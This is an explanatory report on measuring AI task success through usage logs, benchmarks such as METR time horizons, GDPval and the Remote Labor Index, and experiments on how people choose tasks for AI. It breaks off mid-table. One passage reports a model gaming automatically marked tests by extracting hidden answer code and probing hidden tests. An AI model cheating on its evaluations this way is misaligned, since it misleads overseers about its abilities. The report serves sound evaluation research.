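Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped similar conversations in the donated ChatGPT histories without using fixed categories. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2%. Health was the largest in Brazil and India, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria. Programming was most common in India and least common in Brazil. OpenAI's broad categories hide many of these differences, since its "practical guidance" category can include both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice.

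Some of the apparent national differences may come from how the researchers recruited participants. Conversations about ways to earn money online were among the five largest groups in India and Pakistan, as might be expected from people recruited on a site for online jobs. Only about a fifth of all the conversations were for work, and the share would probably have been higher in a sample of office workers.

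### Differences over time

A service's mix of tasks changes as new people join and existing users gain experience. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as they had in their first 28 days. This cumulative count cannot fall, but its growth means a new user's log leaves out many tasks that the same person will try within months.

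Longer-standing Claude users also have a different mix of tasks from new ones. In February 2026, personal use made up 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier, compared with 44% among the newest users. Anthropic points out that the longer-standing group excludes people who tried Claude and gave up. They may have been the ones whose tasks went badly.

The donated histories avoid part of this problem because they follow the same people, so newcomers can't explain changes in use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 users, typically 20 months apart. The proportion of conversations in which users mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. But these participants had all kept using ChatGPT, and people who stopped may have had different habits.

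Tasks also differ a lot between weekdays and weekends. Personal use rises from around 35% of Claude chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about their health, feelings and investments and less about business letters and slides. In Claude Code, people work less on the internal systems behind websites and apps at weekends and more on games, trading programs and AI agents. The type of help people want probably changes too, since OpenAI found that ChatGPT users are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to ask for a finished piece of work or a completed task.

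A sample that covers a full week includes both patterns but can still miss seasonal tasks. For example, tax questions surged in April through the US filing deadline on the 15th, then fell sharply the next day.

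## Success rates on tasks users choose and on tasks researchers assign

Researchers can keep users' choices from affecting a success rate by assigning every model the same fixed set of tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic compared its logs with such a test, using the task length, in hours of human work, at which Claude succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 2 hours on assigned software tasks. In the logs, it was 3.5 hours for API requests and about 19 hours for Claude.ai conversations.

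The logs give longer times than the test, as expected if users hold back tasks that Claude would fail. But the two also differ in who judges success, how task length is measured and how much help the model gets.

### How a model judges success from a transcript

The Claude model that judged success in the January data also estimated how long each task would have taken a person without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. Anthropic found that the model's time estimates were much better when it reasoned in writing first. Its success judgments agreed more closely with human ratings when it was asked a simple question than a detailed one.

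Anthropic could check these judgements only on transcripts it had permission to read. For Claude.ai, it used a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback, and compared the model's answers with a human researcher's. For the API, it used internal and artificial data. People who send feedback may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and Anthropic says neither set fully represents real traffic. It describes the measures as directionally accurate, so they can show that one group of tasks goes better than another, but the exact percentages may be off.

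Some errors in judging success are hard to avoid when reading a transcript. Suppose a manager asks Claude for a spreadsheet formula to work out holiday pay. Claude writes one, and she thanks it and leaves. The transcript looks like a success, even if the formula is wrong for part-time staff and nobody notices until the next payday. A judging model may also share the answering model's mistakes. If Claude misunderstands a rule about holiday pay, another Claude model may misunderstand it too and accept the answer.

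Logs can also make a success look like a failure. A conversation may look unfinished because the user found what she needed and stopped replying. An API record from the middle of a long job may contain a good step but no completed task.

Errors in judging whether tasks succeeded carry over into economic forecasts. When Anthropic allowed for failed tasks, its estimate of how much AI could add to annual labour productivity growth over the next decade fell from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points. If the success rates estimated from the logs are too high, the 1.0 figure is still too high.

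### The 3.5-hour and 19-hour results

Apart from the share of work use, every figure in this comparison of the two platforms rests on Claude's judgement of success or of time:

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Average time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of use that is for work | 46% | 74% |
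| Task length at which success falls to 50% | About 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

Anthropic calculated the last row by grouping the records by O*NET task, comparing each task's success rate with its average estimated length, and fitting a straight line. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for those of five hours or more. The line for Claude.ai fell much more slowly, and Anthropic had to extend it beyond the observed data to get the 19-hour estimate for 50% success.

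Only 49% of API requests succeeded, even though the average request was for 1.7 hours of work, where the line is above 50%. This is probably because the line doesn't weight O*NET tasks by how often people request them. Fixing software errors made up a tenth of API records, but on the plot it is one task among many. The 3.5 hours therefore describes a typical kind of task on the API, and the most common requests seem to succeed less often.

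Small errors in judging success would greatly change the task length at which each line crosses 50%. The API line drops from 60% to 50% over about three hours, or roughly 3 percentage points an hour. If the judging model was too generous by 5 points at every length, the corrected line would reach 50% at about 2 hours, the same as in the assigned test. The Claude.ai line is flatter, so it is even more sensitive. If it passes near the platform's averages, it falls by about 1 point an hour, and a 5-point error would shift its 19-hour crossing point by about five hours. Directionally accurate judgments are enough to establish that longer tasks fail more often, but not where the line crosses 50%.

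### How METR measures a time horizon

The assigned test comes from METR, the evaluation organisation that also studied Claude Code sessions. It measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, testing 12 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks in research and software engineering.

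METR first pays people to do the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt skews less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

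Each model then makes six separate attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))**

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it would succeed on average about half the time on tasks of that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Users could therefore be picking the easier tasks of any given length.

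METR's tasks are also a selected sample. They are self-contained and precisely worded, and a program can usually score the result. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. However, METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

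### Where METR's measurements stand

Several versions of the test have become too easy for the models. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new results fell within the earlier margins of error. But most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

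Models can also cheat on automatically marked tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. When success is judged from a usage log instead, the model reading the transcript may not notice that an apparently finished job has only been made to pass its tests.

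METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

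Results were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for software work would not have predicted either result.

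### Why the log and the test disagree

Anthropic's main explanation for the slow decline on Claude.ai is that users help. A person can break a long job into steps and ask Claude to correct a mistake before it affects later steps. A 19-hour task on Claude.ai might therefore be a series of much shorter ones, with a person checking each result, in which case the log measures what Claude and the user can do together. By contrast, an API record has only one reply, and METR's models get no human help.

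Differences in measurement could explain the API result even if users' choice of tasks had no effect. A judge that was 5 points too generous would be enough, and so would errors in the time estimates. If Claude overestimated human working time by 75%, a task listed as 3.5 hours would really take 2. METR mostly timed people doing the work, while Anthropic had Claude estimate the time from a transcript. METR found that Claude's estimates correlate with known completion times, but the estimates could still all be too long.

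The tasks also differ. METR's are mainly software and related technical work, whereas Claude.ai users also ask for help with essays and holiday plans. Claude judged 78% of conversations about everyday personal matters successful, compared with 61% of those about software development. The software conversations would have taken a person 3.3 hours on average, so 61% still looks high next to a two-hour horizon. But a few very long jobs could produce that average even if most of the conversations were about short ones.

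The remaining explanation is that users choose which tasks to give the AI. Anthropic warns that this selection may inflate the success rates and hide improvements in the models. It expects API customers to choose tasks that are easy to automate and Claude.ai users to choose tasks that benefit from several rounds of work.

METR's results for GPT-5 illustrate how much task selection could affect success rates. Suppose users could recognise the third of roughly two-hour tasks on which GPT-5 always failed, and didn't give it those tasks. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its success rate on the remaining tasks would be 75% instead of 50%. Real users would predict failures less accurately, but avoiding even some of them would lengthen the apparent time horizon.

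Anthropic's data can't separate these explanations. Comparing Claude.ai with the API doesn't isolate the effect of help, because the users, tasks and unit of measurement also differ. Differences between countries provide weak evidence of selection. In countries where users' prompts take more education to understand, Claude's success rate is lower, and Anthropic suggests that educated populations may attempt harder tasks. Among US states, the relationship is reversed and is no longer significant after adjusting for other factors.

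A company could learn more by rerunning a random sample of logged tasks on the same model without the user's later messages, and having experts grade the results. If the success rate fell sharply, much of the original success had depended on users' help. If it stayed high, the logged tasks were probably easier than METR's.

### How expertise changes success in Claude Code

The person giving the instructions affects the success rate too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and defines success in two ways. For *judged success*, a model reads the transcript and judges whether the person achieved their goal. *Verified success* also requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that match the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

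A model also rated how well each user understood the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must follow counts as an expert on that script.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
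| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The measured success rate depends more on how success is defined than on the user's expertise. For the same group of users, it is around 30% if the analyst requires hard evidence and above 90% if partial success counts. Requiring evidence excludes some answers that only look right, but it also excludes real successes that left no trace in the session. Managers had the highest verified success rate in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suggests that they may just be more likely to say when they got what they wanted.

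Experts might do better because they choose easier tasks. To test this, Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. Experts still did better. Anthropic says these controls only partly address the concern, since users can still choose easier tasks within each group.

The ratings of expertise and success may also be circular, because both come from the same transcript. The expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so if a project goes badly because the code is a mess, its owner may look less expert than she is. Part of the measured benefit of expertise could therefore come from the difficulty of the task.

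The tasks changed during the study. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Success rates in code-producing sessions increased over the same months, both for software professionals and for everyone else. If more valuable tasks are harder, the increase in success rates understates Claude Code's improvement. But valuable tasks aren't necessarily harder, and Anthropic estimated value from the prices of freelance jobs, which it calls a coarse measure.

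### What OpenAI's researchers hand to their agents

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives OpenAI's internal estimates of how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

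The researchers chose these tasks themselves. OpenAI cautioned that the researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. Its earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows that the mix of tasks did change during the year. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, measured by the amount of text they produced. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output.

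A shift of this kind can raise the overall success rate considerably. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. In a log with only these two kinds of task, if monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Sorting tasks by length prevents this only if the mix of tasks within each length stays the same.

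But OpenAI says the researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would tend to lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' progress. The published figures don't show which change had the larger effect. Better agents probably account for a good part of the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months, because the rise is large and METR's fixed tests also show rapid improvement.

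The September analysis used an AI classifier to assess whether each task had succeeded. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention by a person. If every intervention was necessary, agents working alone would have completed fewer than half of those tasks. This supports the idea that users' corrections explain much of the long horizon on Claude.ai, though some researchers may have intervened when the agent would have recovered anyway.

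That analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the reported success rate is 57%, but the real one could be from 40% to 70%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in exploratory research, where it may take weeks to find out whether an idea was good.

OpenAI's results also suggest that users' choices don't always make AI look better. In October, its agents finished slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them, while METR's November tests put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. The agents may not all have used those models, and the two methods differ. Still, Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

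Several features of the work could outweigh the effect of researchers choosing their own tasks. Their tasks depend on a large private codebase and on unwritten decisions, whereas METR's instructions contain everything a contractor needs. Researchers can also run several agents at once at no personal cost, so it makes sense for them to try tasks with a low chance of success. They may still avoid giving agents tasks they think are hopeless, in which case the success rate on all their work would be even lower than the rate in the log, and METR's tests would overstate it by more.

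### Samples drawn from paid human work

Researchers can also avoid the effect of users choosing the tasks by giving an AI jobs that people have been paid to do. Two 2025 benchmarks that used such jobs produced very different results.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

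The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. A typical project took the freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. At the benchmark's launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These scores all come from models that are now well out of date, but the gap between the two benchmarks in the same autumn shows that success rates depend heavily on which paid work researchers sample and what standard they use to judge it.

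Each benchmark covers a different selection of work. GDPval covers occupations in which most of the work is digital, and the professionals who wrote its tasks had to describe each one completely in a single request, with the necessary files attached. This leaves out jobs where much of the effort is finding out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index contains only work that clients are willing to send to a stranger, and it excludes projects that need continuing contact with the client. It includes a lot of design and multimedia work, but little of the routine correspondence and record-keeping that office workers do every day.

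Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real tasks from its staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), including the two models that scored highest on Epoch's own index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The tasks come from a single research organisation, so another kind of organisation, such as a law firm, might get quite different results.

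As people use AI more, it may increasingly affect which jobs appear in samples of paid work. If clients start giving simple logos and short translations to a chatbot instead of freelancers, a new sample of freelance projects will consist mostly of jobs that clients didn't trust to AI. A model could then score lower on the new sample than on the old one even if it had improved. Usage logs have the opposite bias, because they contain the tasks that people did give to AI.

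## Experiments on how people decide what to give an AI

User selection inflates an observed success rate only if users can tell, at least roughly, which tasks the AI will do well. Researchers have tested how people form these expectations and how accurate the expectations are. Many of the experiments used models that are now obsolete, so the reported success rates are out of date, but people's habits of judgement have probably changed more slowly.

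### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can try an AI on every task, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the *human generalization function*. It gives the belief of a person who has seen the AI's answer to one question, x′, that the AI will answer another question, x, correctly.

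In an online survey, participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most estimates didn't change. For example, a correct answer about a TV sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change someone's mind, and retrained it after each stage of the survey. By design, the resulting dataset of 18,972 responses contains more changes of mind than random pairs would produce.

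BERT could also predict people's reactions to new pairs. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it would correctly identify the pair that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the AI's previous answer was correct. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. They also react more to failure than to success. BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a changed estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

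### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable calculus problem may conclude that it can do all three.

Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. She gives the weaker model only the arithmetic, and it gets everything right. She gives the stronger model all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, or 67%. The stronger model has the lower observed success rate, even though it can answer every question the weaker one can and 100 more. The rate falls here because she overestimates the improvement, whereas in the earlier example of a new model it fell because users correctly noticed one.

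To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with BERT's predictions of how confident people would be in them. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. They then counted each wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one, to represent a cautious user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model. With this weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

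That gap is tiny. With such weights, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. The results imply that people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. BERT supplied these beliefs, and no participant chose which questions to give a model. The calculus example proves that a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it, but the measurements are only weak evidence that this happened with GPT-4.

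### Expectations that carry over between tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's beliefs over a longer series of AI answers. In the experiment, 240 people used one AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI was simulated with scripted answers so that the researchers could fix its accuracy on each task. Each participant decided 30 times whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own.

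Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as probability theory prescribes. These beliefs were the main influence on whether they relied on the AI.

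This supports the assumption that expectations guide what people submit, but those expectations come partly from seeing the AI do other tasks. Someone who has seen an AI make grammar mistakes may not ask it to plan a trip, even if it plans trips well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported a similar pattern with earlier systems. People expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Vafa's participants generalised less, perhaps because they saw only one answer at a time.

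### Judging AI by what people find hard

We expect someone who can solve a difficult equation to be able to add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason the same way about AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success was not correlated with how hard people found a problem.

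Participants still gave ChatGPT lower chances on problems that people find hard, although difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected other participants' predictions of a person's results. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem and gained more when it solved a hard one.

Mistaken expectations of this kind can leave a log's success rate unbiased. If users had submitted only the problems that people find easy, the log would have contained no hard problems, but ChatGPT's observed success rate would, by luck, still have been about 82%. In the formal model, the covariance between submission and success would be zero.

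In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 choices between a human and the AI, with feedback after each one. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems, for an overall success rate of 72%. But when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, which lowers the overall rate to 66%. When the same AI was presented as a "black box", only 15% did. Someone reading a usage log could not detect the mistake, because the AI's success rate is 66% under either policy.

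How understandable an error seems also affects people's choices outside the laboratory. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Each answer was useless, but some were closer to the question than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Some tasks may therefore be missing from a log because one bizarre answer put people off an AI that is usually right.

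People also misjudge what an AI will choose when there is no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's, and tended to expect the AI to share their own preferences.

### Consultants and the limits of GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals judge AI better in their own field. The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. The results first circulated that year.

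The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, a task that pretests had shown GPT-4 could help with. Those with AI completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers.

The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, along with interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

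| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants tended to trust GPT-4's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. If they had recognised the limit, they could have ignored GPT-4 and done as well as the group without it. The introduction to prompting didn't help them see the limit and may have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups was only borderline significant.

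Users who can't tell which tasks an AI can do will give it some that it can't. This should lower the observed success rate if someone notices the failures. In this experiment, graders who didn't know the right answer rated the arguments of consultants with AI as more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong. A model that judges success from a transcript could be misled in the same way.

The researchers chose the brand case because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks in ordinary work. The consultants also didn't choose the case. Current models might well solve it, and users would now need to recognise a different limit.

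### Using AI when it saves no time

People also give AI tasks that they could do faster themselves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,691 people on short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group, who had a chatbot available, used it for 47%.

In the second experiment, people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds on average. On the easier tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower, largely because writing prompts took time. They were much better at predicting how long a task would take without AI than with it.

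Under the simple model of user choice, people submit a task only when doing so saves time on average, so a log would not contain sums like 27 plus 56. In practice people do submit such sums, and the correct answers count as successes even though they save no time. A log with many of these entries will have a high success rate for reasons that have little to do with careful selection. Participants in the experiment had a chatbot beside them, and people may use AI less for such tasks when they don't.

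### METR's developer trials

Software developers' expectations about AI have made its effects harder to measure, even in a randomized trial. In February, METR (2026) described what went wrong between its first and second trials of AI tools.

The first experiment ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so a difference in completion time should come from the AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had substantially overestimated how much AI would speed them up.

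The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now appeared to reduce completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. By then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

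Random assignment can't correct for this because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose she has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven would take nine hours each and the other three would take two hours each. If she submits all ten, the trial will show that AI reduces the average time by 31%. If she withholds the three that AI helps with most, it will show a reduction of only 10%.

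A usage log would have the opposite bias. The three missing tasks are the ones she most wants to give to AI, so they would appear in her log but not in the trial.

Developers also made choices after the random assignment. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long any single task took.

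METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup, and only very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown. It cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Withholding tasks biases the estimates downwards only if developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most. Their forecasts in the first trial were wrong on average, but they could still have ranked their tasks correctly.

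METR is considering several other designs. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade more developers to accept work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding tasks, but those tasks would be less realistic than ones from their own projects. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects.

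AI can also change which tasks developers do. If an agent makes it easy to write a small tool that nobody would otherwise have written, the developer saves many hours compared with writing it by hand, but the tool may be worth little. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about the speed of work and its value. Time savings calculated from usage logs can overstate AI's value in the same way, since logs include tasks that people would never have done without AI.

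### Do users learn what works?

People might get better at choosing tasks for an AI as they gain experience. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Conversations in the more experienced group were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude.

Part of the difference between longer-standing and newer users comes from the tasks they bring. When Anthropic compared conversations about the same O*NET task and in the same narrow group of requests, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after further controls for the model, the country and whether the use was for work. Longer-standing users also seem to attempt more demanding tasks, as their prompts required almost one more year of schooling to understand for each extra year since sign-up. Revising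 manuscripts and AI research were typical of older accounts, while haikus and party food were typical of new ones.

These results are consistent with users learning, but early adopters may have been different from the start. Many were probably programmers or other technical workers who would have done well from the first day. People whose conversations went badly are also more likely to have left. Suppose half of all new users succeed 60% of the time and the other half 70%. If half of the less successful group quit, the average rises from 65% to about 67% without anyone learning. The whole group would have to quit to produce the full 5-point gap. With groups this similar, departures alone are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but departures and differences between early and late adopters could together explain much of it.

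Controlling for the type of task doesn't account for differences between tasks of the same type. Experienced users may bring harder versions, in which case the 3-point gap understates their skill. Or they may have learned which versions to avoid, which would raise their success rate without improving how they work with Claude. Following the same people from their first week would remove the differences between early and late adopters, though the models would also improve in the meantime.

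Experimental results on learning are less encouraging, at least over short periods. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more convinced that it was faster. A single session had made people more likely to use AI and worse at judging its speed. Months of use may teach people more, especially when mistakes have consequences.

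### Abilities that users leave untried

Users who underestimate an AI leave some of its abilities unused. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a *capability overhang* as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The company measured this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message.

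According to the report, 19% of active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, had never used data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. Their employers were already paying for these features, so price doesn't explain why individual users hadn't tried them.

An unused feature isn't necessarily a missed opportunity, since some of these people may have no data to analyse. Reasoning tokens are also a poor measure of ability because they measure how much reasoning the model does, whether or not the answer is good. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises OpenAI for treating greater use of reasoning as a sign of productivity and for not mentioning that it would itself benefit most from increased use. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that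 talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need.

Both explanations can be true of different users. Gans argues that people who can't tell where a model is reliable may not notice when it improves. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff used Codex much more during a month of training sessions, though they had probably had suitable work for it all along.

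## Usage compared with job task lists and surveys of workers

Comparing a usage log with O*NET shows which tasks are missing from the log but not why. To learn more about those tasks, researchers need evidence from outside the log. Some have had raters judge which tasks a language model could do, and others have surveyed workers.

### Theoretical exposure

*Theoretical exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that raters judge a language model could do or greatly speed up. In the best-known version, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The human raters and GPT-4, which also rated tasks, had to assume a model that could process at most 2,000 words at once and had no access to recent facts.

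Eloundou and colleagues estimated that, by this measure, about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. They rated descriptions of tasks and did not test a model on the tasks themselves. They also warned that social, economic or regulatory factors may prevent a technically feasible speedup.

The theoretical exposure ratings date from early 2023 and estimate what was feasible with a particular kind of model. A task that scored 0 then may be routine for an AI agent now.

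### Observed exposure

*Observed exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with AI, according to usage logs. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic calculated it in *Labor market impacts of AI* from Claude usage in August and November 2025. A task counts as covered if Eloundou's raters considered it feasible with AI and the logs show enough work-related use of Claude for it. It gets full weight if Claude does it with little human input and half weight if a person works through it with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

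Data entry keyers, who type information from documents into databases, have an observed exposure of 67%. The tasks and time shares below are invented to show how such a figure could arise:

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use in Claude's logs | Adds to theoretical exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from documents | 60% | 1 | Automated | 60 points | 60 points |
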